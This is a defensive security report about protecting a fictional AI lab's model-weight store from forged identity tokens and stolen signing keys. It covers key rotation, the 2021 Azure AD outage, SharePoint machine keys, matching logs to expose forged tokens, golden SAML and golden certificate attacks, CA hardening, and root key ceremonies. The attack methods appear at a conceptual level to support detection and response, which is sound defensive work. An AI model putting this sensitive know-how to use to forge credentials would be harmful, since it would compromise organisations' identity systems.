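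Microsoft's *Emergency rotation of the AD FS certificates* warns that the procedure revokes the old certificates immediately and may cause an outage until every partner has the new ones. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* tells administrators to send the new public key by hand to partners that can't read metadata, then revoke all their own users' Microsoft 365 refresh tokens, which programs exchange for new access tokens without a login. An attacker may have used a forged token to obtain a genuine refresh token, which would keep working after the old certificate is gone.

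### The Azure AD outage of 15 March 2021

Removing a key by mistake can do as much damage as a failed login system. In March 2021, Microsoft mistakenly removed a key for Azure Active Directory (Azure AD), now called Entra. Microsoft's *Preliminary RCA* (2021) explains that an automated system regularly removed keys that were no longer in use. Staff had marked one key "retain" for longer than usual because a complicated migration between clouds still needed it. A bug made the system ignore the mark and remove the key.

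The published metadata changed at about 19:00 UTC. As applications fetched it, they stopped trusting tokens signed with the missing key, and their users lost access. *Notification* (Turscak, 2021) lists Teams, Office, Dynamics, Xbox Live and the Azure portal among the affected services.

Microsoft restored the metadata at 21:05, but applications recovered at different speeds because they saved keys in different ways. Some of Microsoft's storage systems kept the faulty metadata until engineers forced them to refresh. The incident ended at 09:25 the next day, more than 12 hours after the correction.

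Microsoft's backup authentication system could issue tokens, but this didn't help because relying parties still needed the published keys to check them. After an outage in September 2020, Microsoft was introducing safeguards for changes to Azure AD in two phases. The first phase covered adding keys, but the second, which covered removing them, wasn't due until mid-2021.

This outage may not be the one after which Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys. The preliminary report doesn't connect the two. The Cyber Safety Review Board linked the other outage to manual rotation, whereas in this one an automated system removed a key from the enterprise provider.

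A simple check could have caught the mistake. Before removing a key, the system could search the identity provider's log for unexpired tokens signed with it, and stop the removal if it finds any. This is more reliable than a "retain" mark because it depends on how the key is being used rather than on someone remembering to mark it. A person needs to be able to override the check in an emergency, when the owner has to withdraw a key that is still in use.

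Long-lived saved copies are a serious problem after a theft, but they are useful in an outage like this. Suppose every relying party saves keys for 24 hours and fetches them only when its copy expires, at times spread evenly over the day. Only about 9 per cent would have fetched the faulty version in the 125 minutes before Microsoft restored the metadata, compared with all of them if they had saved keys for an hour. That 9 per cent might then have had to wait up to a day for the correction, unless they also fetched keys on seeing an unknown identifier. The missing key's identifier would have been unknown to them, so it would have triggered a new fetch.

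Different applications need different settings. Larkfield could reasonably have the weight store refresh its keys every few minutes and accept a greater risk of interrupted work, while email and payroll keep theirs for a day. A forged payroll login would be harmful, but so would a clerical mistake that locked the whole company out of email, and the mistake is probably more likely.

### SharePoint keys that outlived the patch

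In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint Server, document-sharing software that organisations run on their own machines. The flaws let them steal the server's machine keys, which protect data that the server sends to a browser and later accepts back. Someone with the keys can forge that data to make the server run commands. These keys don't sign identity tokens, but the attacks show that someone who has stolen a key can keep using it after the owner fixes the flaw, if the key is still in use.

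Microsoft first published *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) on 19 July, after its regular July update had only partly fixed the flaws. By 21 July it had published full fixes for all supported versions. Microsoft said it was "critical" that customers also replace the machine keys and restart the web server on every SharePoint machine. In CRN's *‘Patching Is Not Enough’ With Microsoft SharePoint Server Attacks*, an analyst at the security firm GuidePoint explained that the attacker still has access after the patch if the customer doesn't replace the keys.

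The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Remediation Guide for a Compromised SharePoint Environment related to CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771* tells victims to rebuild the server or restore it from a backup, then install the update, replace the keys and restart the web server, in that order. If an administrator replaces the keys before installing the update, an attacker can use the unpatched flaw to steal the new ones. Without the restart, the web server may keep using the old keys from memory.

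### When the intruder is still inside

Replacing a key doesn't remove an intruder. Someone who controls a signing server can copy the new key as easily as the old one, or have an HSM sign with whichever key is current. One objection to frequent rotation is therefore that it makes more work for administrators while barely hindering such an intruder. CERT-EU's advice on SharePoint partly supports this objection. It recommends isolating a vulnerable server and checking it for intruders before installing the update, and replacing the keys only after that.

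Rotation still limits an intruder who keeps access to the system. It makes useless any copies of the old key that the intruder has sold or passed on, and any tokens stockpiled with future start times. The intruder also has to come back for each new key, which gives defenders more chances to notice. Many thieves no longer have access at all. They may have found the key in an old backup, or lost their way in when somebody replaced a laptop, without the owner ever knowing they were there.

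The objection is convincing if the new key goes on a server that the intruder controls. It doesn't apply if Larkfield generates the key in a new HSM attached to a freshly built signing server, with different administrator accounts, and moves the relying parties to that server. The intruder would then have to break in again.

The harder decision is whether to act before the investigation is complete. Replacing a key alerts the intruder, and investigators often want to watch for a few days to find every way in. Waiting may be a reasonable risk for most systems, but not for the weight store, because it gives the thief time to finish stealing the weights. That is worse than the risk that an alerted thief may try to hurry. Larkfield should make the weight store stop trusting the key at once, even though this will stop work on the weights, and replace the key again later if the investigation finds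 that the intruder could have reached the new one.

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Every identity provider will eventually have to change its signature algorithm as well as its keys. A large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from the published public key, however carefully the private key is stored. Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* forecasts that such a machine will more likely than not exist by 2035.

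Protecting token signing against quantum computers is less urgent than protecting encryption. Attackers can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a quantum computer, but a forged token is useful only while relying parties still trust the key. A quantum computer built in 2035 couldn't be used against a key retired in 2026 after 90 days, but a ten-year SAML certificate issued today would still be valid.

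Products are behind the standards for post-quantum cryptography. NIST standardised a post-quantum signature algorithm, ML-DSA, in 2024, and NIST's *News & Updates* (2025) dates the final version of its advice on crypto agility (the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding a system) to December 2025. Microsoft's target for adopting post-quantum algorithms in its own critical products is 2029. Duende's documentation still lists only RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms for signing tokens, and a quantum computer could break both.

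Size is one practical obstacle. The signature on Ana's token is 86 characters long. The smallest ML-DSA signature would be 3,227 characters long, which is most of the roughly four kilobytes that browsers allow for a cookie, and the token's claims take up space too. Applications that keep tokens in cookies will need to store them somewhere else.

A change of signing algorithm can follow the same steps as a planned rotation. The identity provider publishes a key for the new algorithm next to the old one, and switches each application to the new key once that application can check the new signatures. Duende's product can keep keys for several algorithms and choose between them for each application. But an application is no safer than before until it stops accepting the old key, because a forger can still use the weaker algorithm.

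## Detecting tokens the identity provider never issued

Rotation limits how long a stolen key works, but Larkfield also needs a way to detect the theft. Every token an application accepts should match a record of the identity provider issuing it, and every issued token should match a login. A token that a thief signs on their own computer with a copied key can pass every check the application makes, but both records will be missing. Microsoft made this comparison in 2023, but only after the State Department had reported the intrusion.

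### Following a token back to a login

Suppose a Larkfield researcher reads a file of weights. This leaves four records, shown here in simplified form with invented identifiers:

```
09:02:11  login      user u-30117, session s-771, security key
09:12:40  issued     token 5d1e, session s-771, user u-30117,
                     key 2026-09-a, audience cloud
09:12:41  exchanged  token 5d1e for access token c-9082, role weight-reader
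09:14:05  read       access token c-9082, file model-7/part-12
```

Larkfield starts with the last line and works up. The weight store's log shows the access token, the cloud token service's log shows the token that the researcher exchanged for it, and the identity provider's log shows the session and then the login. Stopping after one step would miss a forgery, because a thief who presents a forged staff token to the cloud token service gets a genuine access token in return. The read then matches a genuine exchange, but the identity provider's log, one line further up, has no record of issuing the staff token.

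| Record | Fields needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | User, session, time, login method | Identity vendor |
| Issuance | Token identifier, session, user, audience, key identifier, issue and expiry times | Identity vendor |
| Signature | Key, time, running count | Whoever runs the HSM, here the identity vendor |
| Exchange | Identifiers of both tokens, user, role, time | Cloud provider, in Larkfield's account |
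| Use | Access token identifier, file, network address, time | Cloud provider, in Larkfield's account |

Larkfield therefore can't match staff tokens unless its identity vendor supplies the first two records. Matching training programs' tokens is easier because Larkfield's own platform team runs the cluster that issues them. Programs don't log in, but the cluster records when it starts each one, and that record can replace the login record.

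A forger who has seen a genuine token can copy its identifier, so the check should also compare the user, audience, key identifier and times. The most reliable method is for both the identity provider and the service that accepts the token to log a hash of the whole token. Any change to the token changes the hash, so a token whose hash matches is genuine, though it may have been stolen. The search must start from each token used and look for the matching login, because searching from logins would find many tokens that were never used, which is normal.

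### Lost records look like forgeries

Logging systems lose records, which makes some genuine tokens look forged. Suppose a large identity provider issues 20 million tokens a day, applications accept all of them, and 0.01 per cent of the issuance records go missing. Then 2,000 genuine tokens a day would look forged, and a real forgery would be hard to find among them. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to clear each one, the checks would take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people.

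A weight store that receives 5,000 tokens a day would have 0.5 false alarms a day at the same loss rate. If the login and exchange logs lose records equally often, the figure rises to about 1.5 a day, which one person can still investigate properly. A lab should therefore start matching at the weight store, then add the systems whose administrators can change who has access to it, and leave email for later.

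An average loss of 0.01 per cent over a year could come from a single 53-minute outage. That outage would make about 730,000 genuine tokens look forged at the large provider and about 180 at the weight store. An intruder who knew about the outage, or caused it, could use forged tokens while nobody could match them.

The identity provider can number its issuance records consecutively, so that a lost record leaves a visible gap. If 180 numbers are missing and 181 different tokens have no record, at least one of those tokens is probably forged. The provider can also send each record to two separate logs. If each log independently loses 0.01 per cent of its records, both will lose the same record only once in 100 million records, and the large provider's 2,000 false alarms a day will fall to one every five days. Real failures are rarely so independent, since a fault in the program that writes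 the records would affect both logs.

### Checking before access

Matching logs detects a forged token only after an application has accepted it, whereas Google's design can reject the token beforehand. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google gives each credential a unique identifier when it issues it and records the identifier in a database, so it can later verify that it issued the credential. Google uses these stateful tokens as much as possible. It also shortened the validity period for the stateless tokens it still accepts.

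A lost record does less harm in this design. A user whose genuine token has no database entry has to log in again, which takes a minute and doesn't involve an analyst. An outage does more harm, because nobody can open anything until the database is working. A company that only matches logs afterwards would fall behind on its checks during an outage and catch up later.

The Board's caveat that this isn't possible for third-party services is a little too strong. Such a service normally checks the signature itself and has no access to the provider's database. But a service that uses back-channel presentation requests each token from the issuer, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out that this gives it a chance to detect tokens the issuer never made. In practice, though, the provider can't force thousands of outside developers to use back-channel presentation.

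The weight store receives only 5,000 tokens a day, or one every 17 seconds, so the gateway in front of it could hold each request until it has found the matching records. But cloud logs can take several minutes to appear. Larkfield could instead let the request through and limit how fast weights can leave. At 100 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes takes more than five hours. If matching exposes the forgery after 15 minutes, the thief will have copied 90 gigabytes, less than 5 per cent of the total.

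### Matching AD FS logs after SolarWinds

The US government attributes the SolarWinds campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*. Companies that ran AD FS had an advantage over customers of a hosted provider in looking for forgeries, because they held the login and issuance records themselves. A genuine login to a cloud service through AD FS normally leaves three events on the company's own servers:

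| Server | Event number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Domain controller, which handles Windows logins | 4769 | The user's computer asked for a ticket to use a service |
| AD FS | 1202 | AD FS checked the user's credentials and accepted them |
| AD FS | 1200 | AD FS issued a token |

A forged SAML response bypasses both servers, so the only trace is the login at the cloud service. Sygnia's *Detection And Hunting Of Golden SAML Attack* recommends listing all SAML logins at the cloud service and looking for any without the three events. An attacker could create the first event by requesting a ticket, but couldn't create the other two without logging in to AD FS. Defenders also have to match each event to the right user, because an attacker could otherwise hide a forged administrator login behind a genuine login to a junior account.

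The rule needs to look back over the whole session, because requiring all three events within a few minutes of every login would flag a large part of the staff. Microsoft defines event 1202 as a check of fresh credentials, so somebody who logs in at nine and opens a second application at ten can have a new 1200 without a new 1202. Windows also reuses tickets for hours.

AD FS writes to its own log, and Splunk's *A Golden SAML Journey* shows administrators how to collect it along with the domain controller's events. Splunk also collects event 1007, which Windows records when somebody exports a certificate. This event could reveal the theft of the key before any forgery, but a thief can copy a key in ways that don't trigger it. The company should send all these events to a separate system as they occur, because an intruder who controls AD FS well enough to steal its key can probably also delete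 its logs.

The method covers only federated logins. LogRhythm lists two other ways to connect Windows accounts to Microsoft's cloud, password hash synchronisation and pass-through authentication, and warns that attackers can exploit those as well. The method also doesn't help if the intruder makes the cloud service trust an extra identity provider, because the company will never see that provider's logs. The US National Security Agency's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), issued during the SolarWinds investigation, included advice to look for unexpected trust relationships in Azure Active Directory, and Rogers passed its advice on to Okta's customers. A token from an issuer that isn't on Larkfield's list should raise an alarm without any matching.

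Defenders still use the method. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Forged SAML Tokens* (2025), part of a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, relies on the same three events.

### What Entra's identifiers allow

Entra's customers can't read the logs of its signing systems, but since 2025 they have been able to compare Entra's login records with activity in several Microsoft services. Each access token contains two identifiers. The session ID is the same for everything that follows from one login, and the unique token identifier belongs to a single token, as Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID Boosts Identity Security with Linkable Token Identifiers* explains.

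Microsoft announced a public preview in its *May 2025* (2025). On 28 July 2025, a Microsoft employee wrote that every Entra token now included the session ID of its original login by default. She was replying to a customer's complaint that the identifiers used to be missing from many Teams log entries. Microsoft lists the identifiers as available in the logs for Entra logins, Exchange Online, Teams, SharePoint and Graph, the interface programs use to reach data in Microsoft's cloud.

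To find a forged token, an analyst has to start from the Exchange Online log and look for identifiers that never appear in Entra's logs. The search has to include Entra's separate logs for service accounts and for tokens that programs fetch on a user's behalf, or the analyst will mistake thousands of legitimate tokens for forgeries. Microsoft tells analysts to work in the opposite direction, starting with a user in the login log and searching the other logs for that token or session. This suits a stolen session. In Microsoft's example, an attacker phished a user's credentials, started a new session, and created applications through Graph to keep access and take data.

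Session IDs in the logs would probably have helped the victims of the 2023 theft, if they had also had the mailbox log. The Board found that the logs available to customers didn't show how the tokens in that intrusion were related. A forged token with an invented session ID would now stand out, and one with a copied ID would show that ID in use from a second place.

Larkfield should match only on identifiers that the issuer sets. Entra's login log also has a correlation ID that groups related logins, but Microsoft can't guarantee its accuracy because the value depends on what the user's software sends, and a forger controls that software. Larkfield also has to add equivalent logging to its other applications, since Microsoft's list covers only Microsoft's own services.

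### Signals that need less data

A monitoring system can detect some forgeries without any matching. The best example is the use of a retired key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest watching for references to retired key identifiers, as a sign of either misconfiguration or attempted misuse. The system can distinguish the two if it keeps the old public keys after the applications have dropped them. Anyone can write an old key identifier into a token, and a badly configured test program may do so by accident. But an alarm should almost never be false if the signature is valid and the token's issue time is later than the key's retirement, because somebody must still have a private key that Larkfield thought it had destroyed.

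A token's claims can also show that it was forged. An application that refuses a token because its lifetime is too long should also report it, since the token is either forged or the result of a serious mistake. MITRE recommends looking for unusual lifetimes, issuers and claims. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call for an immediate alert when a token has the wrong audience or none. These checks take little effort and catch careless forgers, but somebody who has studied a genuine token can copy its lifetime and format exactly. The forger still has to use the access, and the State Department's mailbox rule detected the 2023 group from that activity, without any records from the issuer.

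Hidden markers are harder to copy. The Board reports that some cloud providers add proprietary data to their tokens to detect tokens they didn't issue. It cautions that an attacker might notice and reproduce the data. A fixed pattern is more vulnerable to this than a marker that depends on a second secret.

For example, the token identifier could be a random number followed by a keyed hash (HMAC) of that number and the token's other claims. The provider would compute the hash with a marker key stored separately from the signing key. Both parts look random to an outsider. A thief with only the signing key would have to guess the hash, and couldn't reuse one from a genuine token because the claims would differ. Checking the hash requires no issuance record, so lost logs don't cause false alarms.

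Only a system with the marker key can check a token for the marker. The provider can give the key to its own services, but if every relying party had it, an attacker could steal it from the least secure one. The provider also has to decide what happens when a token fails the check. If applications reject the token, an attacker may work out that the marker exists. A silent alert keeps the marker secret and lets investigators watch the attacker, which may be acceptable for email. At the weight store, Larkfield should reject the token.

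### When the real system signs the forgery

Everything so far works best against a copied key. In signing-oracle abuse, the intruder has the provider's own equipment do the signing, and the issuance record may be perfectly genuine. Whether a comparison exposes the forgery depends on where the intruder gets in:

| What the intruder does | Issuance record | Login record | HSM signature count |
|---|---|---|---|
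| Signs elsewhere with a copied key | Missing | Missing | Normal |
| Sends a forged token's hash straight to the HSM | Missing | Missing | One more than the issuance log |
| Makes the token-issuing software create a token | Present | Missing | Normal |
| Makes the login software report a false login | Present | Present | Normal |

In the third row, the token appears in the issuance log like any other, and only the missing login reveals it, so Larkfield has to trace each token back to a login. A hidden marker wouldn't help, because the real software would add it to this token too.

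The HSM's signature count matters most in the second row, before anyone uses the token. If an intruder signs a hundred tokens now, with start dates months ahead, applications have nothing to match until the first one arrives, but the count would be a hundred too high on the day of the break-in. The Board doesn't mention signature counts, but it wants providers to log all access to private keys and analyse those logs continuously, and a provider that does so will have the counts.

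None of the three comparisons catches the case in the last row. Larkfield can still catch it if the login record contains evidence that the login software couldn't have forged. When a researcher uses a physical security key, the key signs a fresh challenge from the identity provider. If the vendor includes that signature in the record, a separate system at Larkfield that keeps its own list of the researchers' public keys can check it again. An intruder on the login server could write "security key used" in the log but couldn't produce the signature. The checking system also has to reject any signature it has seen before, because the intruder could otherwise reuse one from an earlier login.

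### How long to keep the records

A forgery may be discovered years after the key was stolen, as may have happened with Microsoft's key. The Board proposes keeping records of access to a key for at least two years after the key expires, which allows for such a delay, and suggests ten years or more for some high-value logs. It proposes keeping logs of access to customers' data for at least six months by default, at no extra charge.

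The difference between those retention periods is a problem because matching needs both issuance and access records. If Larkfield learned today that someone had stolen a key 18 months ago, it might still have every issuance record but only the last six months of access records. It then couldn't check whether forged tokens were used at the weight store in the first year after the theft. The lab should keep the weight store's access log for as long as the identity provider's records.

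At 500 bytes a record, 20 million tokens a day produce 10 gigabytes of records a day, or about 3.7 terabytes a year. The weight store, where the records matter most, accounts for only 5,000 tokens a day, or less than one gigabyte a year, so Larkfield could easily keep ten years of its records. They should be stored where they are hard to lose or alter. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require tamper-resistant logs, and the administrators of the signing system shouldn't be able to edit or delete the records.

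## Protecting the enterprise certificate authority

A thief with the key to Larkfield's certificate authority (CA) can forge a login certificate, known as a golden certificate, and use it to get a genuine token from the identity provider. Tracing that token back to a login won't expose the thief, because the login really happened.

Internal certificates also give access to other systems, such as the private network connections (VPNs) and Wi-Fi that Hicks mentions in *Strong Certificate Mapping Enforcement February 2025*. In a company that uses Windows, the most important system is Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users and computers, because its administrators control the company's Windows servers and laptops. Companies can also let people log in to cloud services and other servers with certificates, either directly or, as at Larkfield, through the identity provider. All these systems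 rely on the CA to establish who somebody is, so the CA's key is an identity root.

### How a domain controller decides to trust a certificate

Suppose Ana logs in to her laptop with a certificate on a smartcard. Here is the certificate in simplified form, with invented values:

```
serial number      61 00 3a 9f
issuer             Larkfield Issuing CA
valid              7 October 2026 to 7 October 2027
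use                logging in
name               ana@larkfield.example
account SID        S-1-5-21-(domain number)-48213
revocation list    pki.larkfield.example/issuing.crl
public key         (Ana's)
signature          (made with the CA's private key)
```

The smartcard signs a message with Ana's private key, and the laptop sends the message and the certificate to a domain controller, the server that handles Windows logins. *Certified Pre-Owned* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2021) describes what the domain controller does next. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, which proves that the sender has the matching private key. It checks the certificate's dates and whether the CA has revoked it, and follows the chain of signatures up to a root CA that it trusts. It then looks for the issuing CA in NTAuth, a separate list of CAs allowed to issue certificates for logins.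 It must also work out which account the certificate belongs to.

Windows CAs add themselves to the NTAuth list automatically. A CA set up years ago to encrypt printer traffic may therefore be able to issue certificates that allow login as anyone in the company, including administrators.

### Golden certificates

A golden certificate passes all these checks because the forger signs it with the CA's real key. Schroeder and Christensen of SpecterOps published tools for the attack in 2021, though they acknowledged that an older tool had made it possible for years.

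By default, the CA keeps its key in software on its own server. Windows marks the key as exportable, according to Mandiant's *Active Directory Certificate Services*, so anyone with administrator rights on that server can copy it using the ordinary backup menu. The thief can then sign certificates for any active user or machine account on their own computer.

Resetting a user's password doesn't stop an attacker who has forged a certificate in that user's name, because certificate logins don't use the password. Disabling the account blocks logins as that user, but the attacker can forge a certificate for someone else.

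Revocation doesn't work well either. A CA revokes certificates by publishing a signed list of their serial numbers, and it can't list a certificate it has no record of. DigiNotar got around this by creating a second certificate with the same serial number as the forged one, so Schroeder and Christensen's conclusion that forged certificates can't be revoked is slightly too strong. But defenders have to find the forged certificate first, and the thief can replace it in seconds. The thief may also be able to avoid the list altogether, because the certificate contains the list's address. They could put in an address of their own and use the stolen key to sign an empty list.

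A forged certificate also lasts much longer than a forged token. Ana's token expires after an hour, while the forged certificate in Schroeder and Christensen's example was valid for a year. A forger can choose a longer period, up to the expiry of the CA's own certificate, which is valid for five years by default and often for more than ten.

A stolen CA key with a five-year usage period remains usable for another two and a half years on average, compared with weeks for a token-signing key that its owner replaces every three months. Renewing the CA's certificate doesn't necessarily help, because administrators can renew it without changing the key.

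Forging a certificate offline leaves no trace in Active Directory, as Mandiant warns, but using the certificate does. When somebody logs in with a certificate through Kerberos, Active Directory's main login protocol, the domain controller records the certificate's serial number and its thumbprint, a hash of the whole certificate. Schroeder and Christensen suggest comparing these with the CA's list of issued certificates, although they wrote that they knew of no way to detect forged certificates in use.

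The comparison should work for Kerberos logins if the CA's list is complete, because a forger can copy a serial number but not a thumbprint. It doesn't cover the VPN or the identity provider unless they log the same details. An intruder who controls the CA server could also add a false record, so Larkfield should copy each record to another system as soon as the CA issues a certificate.

### What strict certificate mapping stops

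In May 2022, Microsoft tightened how domain controllers match certificates to accounts. Domain controllers had relied on names, which an attacker could manipulate. In one attack that Mandiant describes, an ordinary user created a computer account, gave it a domain controller's network name and requested a certificate. The certificate authority issued a genuine certificate that let the user log in as the domain controller.

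Since the update, the CA normally adds the requester's security identifier (SID) to the certificate. A SID is unique to one account and can't be reused. The domain controller compares it with the SID of the account named in the certificate. In this attack, the certificate would contain the SID of the user's new computer account, so the login would fail. SpecterOps' *Certificates and Pwnage and Patches Oh My* (2022) explains that the change also broke an attack in which people requested certificates in someone else's name.

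According to Microsoft's *KB5014754*, domain controllers began enforcing the stricter matching by default in February 2025. The update of 9 September 2025 made enforcement the only supported mode.

The SID in a certificate shouldn't stop someone who has the CA's key. It is useful because the CA fills it in, but a forger can enter any SID they like. SIDs aren't secret, and *GoldenCert*, part of SpecterOps' documentation for its BloodHound security tool, shows a forged certificate that includes the target's SID. Microsoft's notice about the update covers abuse of genuine certificates and doesn't mention stolen CA keys.

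Matching on a hash of the public key, one of the methods in the notice, might limit a forger. An administrator can record details of Ana's certificate in her account, and Microsoft accepts three kinds as strong: the issuer and serial number, a key identifier, or this hash. Microsoft recommends the first, but a forger with the CA's key can copy the issuer and serial number, and probably the key identifier too, since it is also a field in the certificate. The forger can't pass the hash check without Ana's private key.

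For this to help, Larkfield would also have to make its domain controllers ignore the SID field and accept only recorded certificates. That setting applies to everyone who logs in through Kerberos, and somebody would have to update the record whenever a user got a new certificate. The setting might suit a small, separate domain for administrators, if the lab tested it first.

Strict mapping also fails if an attacker can make the CA write the wrong SID into a certificate. The Certighost flaw made this possible in 2026. Nextron Systems' *Detecting Certighost (CVE-2026-54121)* (2026) describes how an attacker got the CA to look up an identity on the attacker's server, which replied with a domain controller's name and SID. The CA put both into a genuine certificate without checking them against Active Directory.

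According to Zero Networks' *How CertiGhost Turns a Basic Account into a Domain Controller*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on 14 July 2026, and researchers published a working exploit ten days later. Zero Networks advises administrators to check that the fix is both installed and active.

### Evidence of use in real attacks

The evidence that intruders use golden certificates is thin. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers 17 common techniques that the agencies say they have observed. Golden certificates are on the list, according to The Stack. This general claim is credible but much weaker evidence than detailed accounts of particular break-ins, such as those describing the SolarWinds attackers' forged SAML assertions.

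Mandiant reports that attackers have increasingly targeted Microsoft's CA software since 2021, but these attacks include easier methods that don't require the CA's key. Schroeder and Christensen found that nearly every network they examined had a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights through the CA. An attacker who can exploit such a misconfiguration has less need to steal the key. But a victim that never compares its logins with the CA's records probably wouldn't notice a golden certificate, so a lack of reported cases isn't very reassuring.

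### Keeping the CA's key safe

Larkfield should have two levels of CA. A root CA signs the certificates of one or more issuing CAs and otherwise stays switched off and disconnected from every network. The issuing CAs sign certificates for people and laptops. If someone steals an issuing CA's key, the lab can use the root to revoke that CA's certificate, and domain controllers will then reject everything signed with the stolen key, including forgeries that nobody has found. With only one CA, the lab would have to rebuild the whole system.

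The issuing CA's key needs as much protection as the root's, because a thief can use either to log in as an administrator. The lab should generate the issuing key inside an HSM. An HSM is fast enough, since even a thousand certificates a year is only about four each working day.

Many companies already have a CA with its key in software. Microsoft has published instructions for moving such a key into an HSM, and Schroeder and Christensen recommend doing so. But backups may already contain copies of the key, as with the main cluster's key, and those copies will still work after the move. Larkfield should instead create a new CA with a new key in the HSM, move people to it, and then stop trusting the old one.

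An HSM also doesn't stop an administrator of the CA server from misusing the CA. SpecterOps points out that they can still change which kinds of certificate the CA offers and approve requests it had refused. The lab should therefore protect the CA server like a domain controller, with a few dedicated administrators who log in with a second factor. The server shouldn't run monitoring or backup software that the wider IT department controls, and the firewall should block its connections to unfamiliar machines. Nextron Systems notes that the CA program normally contacts only domain controllers, so this rule would have blocked the Certighost lookup.

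Backups of a CA with a software key, including exported key files, full server backups and virtual machine snapshots, need the same protection as the server. With an HSM, the lab can back up the CA's database without the key and keep the HSM's encrypted key backup elsewhere, under different people's control.

### Shortening the login trust list

Larkfield should remove from NTAuth every CA that doesn't need to issue certificates for Windows logins. If nobody logs in to Active Directory with certificates, it can empty NTAuth. Companies sometimes use one CA for several separate Active Directory systems, and anyone who steals that CA's key can log in to any of them.

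A Semperis presentation seems to show that certificates recorded in a user's account are handled separately from NTAuth, so the lab should review those records too. The VPN, the Wi-Fi and the identity provider also have their own lists of trusted CAs. If Larkfield's identity provider stopped accepting certificates and required administrators to use physical security keys, an attacker could no longer use the CA to reach the weights this way.

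Network devices can also hold a CA key. Some companies inspect encrypted web traffic with a device that creates certificates, and several vendors tell customers to give it a CA certificate signed by the company's root. Active Directory won't accept that CA's certificates for login by default, because the CA isn't on the NTAuth list, but a VPN that trusts any certificate chaining to the root might. The root can issue the device a restricted CA certificate, so that the certificates the device creates can't be used for user logins.

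### Alerts on key export

Microsoft's CA software doesn't turn on its audit logs by default. Even with them on, its two backup events (4876 and 4877) appear only when somebody backs up the CA's database. Schroeder and Christensen found that someone who exported only the certificate and private key triggered neither event. Windows itself recorded the export in three other events:

| Event number | What it records |
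|---|---|
| 5058 | Somebody read the file that contains the CA's key |
| 5061 | Somebody opened the key |
| 5059 | Somebody exported the key |

The last one should alert someone immediately, unless the lab has scheduled a backup. Auditing access to the key files can catch some theft tools that don't use the backup menu, but it misses tools that read the disk directly. An intruder who copies the whole virtual machine may not trigger any of these events. The lab could also create a decoy certificate and private key for an unused account, leave them on a file share, and investigate any attempt to log in with them.

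### Replacing a stolen CA key

Schroeder and Christensen refer readers to Microsoft for the full response to a stolen CA key. The way domain controllers check certificates suggests the following order, assuming that Larkfield has an offline root and the thief took an issuing CA's key:

| Step | What Larkfield does | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocks certificate logins to the weight store and disconnects the CA server | Protects the weights while the team prepares |
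| 2 | Gives administrators another way to log in | The next step could lock out the people doing the repairs |
| 3 | Removes the CA from NTAuth and every other trust list | Blocks forged certificates without having to find them |
| 4 | Uses the root to revoke the CA's certificate | Covers systems that the team has forgotten |
| 5 | Ends open sessions and looks for anything the thief changed | The thief can't use a forged certificate to get back in |
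| 6 | Builds a new CA on a clean server, with a new key in an HSM | An intruder on the old server could misuse the new key |
| 7 | Adds the new CA where it is needed and issues new certificates | People can log in normally again |
| 8 | Destroys every copy of the old key but keeps the old CA's records | Investigators still need the records |

The team should remove the old CA from the trust lists before revoking its certificate, because revocation can be slow. An offline root may publish a revocation list only every few months, and domain controllers can keep using a saved copy until it expires. Changes to NTAuth also take time to reach every domain controller, so the team should check that each one rejects a test certificate from the old CA.

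The fifth step may be the largest, because a thief who has logged in as a domain administrator can take other credentials that don't depend on the CA. MITRE ATT&CK's *Steal or Forge Authentication Certificates* (2022) gives the example of golden tickets, which are forged Kerberos tickets that Active Directory accepts as genuine. Larkfield would therefore have to replace the key that protects Kerberos tickets and look for new accounts, changed permissions and unfamiliar CAs in NTAuth.

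If the thief took the root's key, no higher authority could revoke the root's certificate. The lab would have to remove the root from every machine that trusts it and replace every certificate issued under it.

Laptops that need a certificate to join the Wi-Fi can't use that network to fetch a new one after the third step, and the same applies to staff who connect through the VPN. Larkfield needs a temporary network that gives access only to the new CA, and some other way to check who is asking for a certificate. A rehearsal would reveal problems like this, and Schroeder and Christensen recommend rehearsing a root key replacement before anyone has to do one for real.

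## What public certificate authorities' key ceremonies offer as a model

Organisations that run public root keys handle them in key ceremonies, which are scripted, witnessed procedures for generating or using a high-value key. Certificate authorities that browsers trust follow shared minimum rules, the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements. The ceremonies for the root of the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates web addresses into network addresses, are easier to study because the operator publishes its procedures. They are also a fair guide to how certificate authorities work, because ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) is based on a Verisign document of the kind certificate authorities use to set out their practices.

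### The two keys at the root

DNS answers can carry signatures that let a resolver, the system that looks up names for an internet provider or company, detect a false answer. Each level of DNS authenticates the keys of the level below. The root has no level above it to authenticate its key, so every resolver that checks signatures needs the root's public key in its own settings.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds the private half of that key. The root key signs only the list of current keys, and Verisign signs the directory's contents with its own working key. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2025), this split means that the root key makes few signatures and can change rarely, while Verisign's key signs more and changes every 90 days. IANA, the ICANN arm that manages the root, lists about four ceremonies a year in *Root KSK Ceremonies*,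 each normally approving three months of Verisign's keys.

### Who has to be in the room

The HSMs that hold the root key sit in safes at two sites, behind several layers of doors that require two-factor authentication. Cameras record everyone who enters. Using the key takes at least seven people in four roles:

| Step | Who is needed |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | The ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
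| Open the safes | One of two controllers for each of two safe roles |
| Activate the HSM | Three of seven crypto officers |

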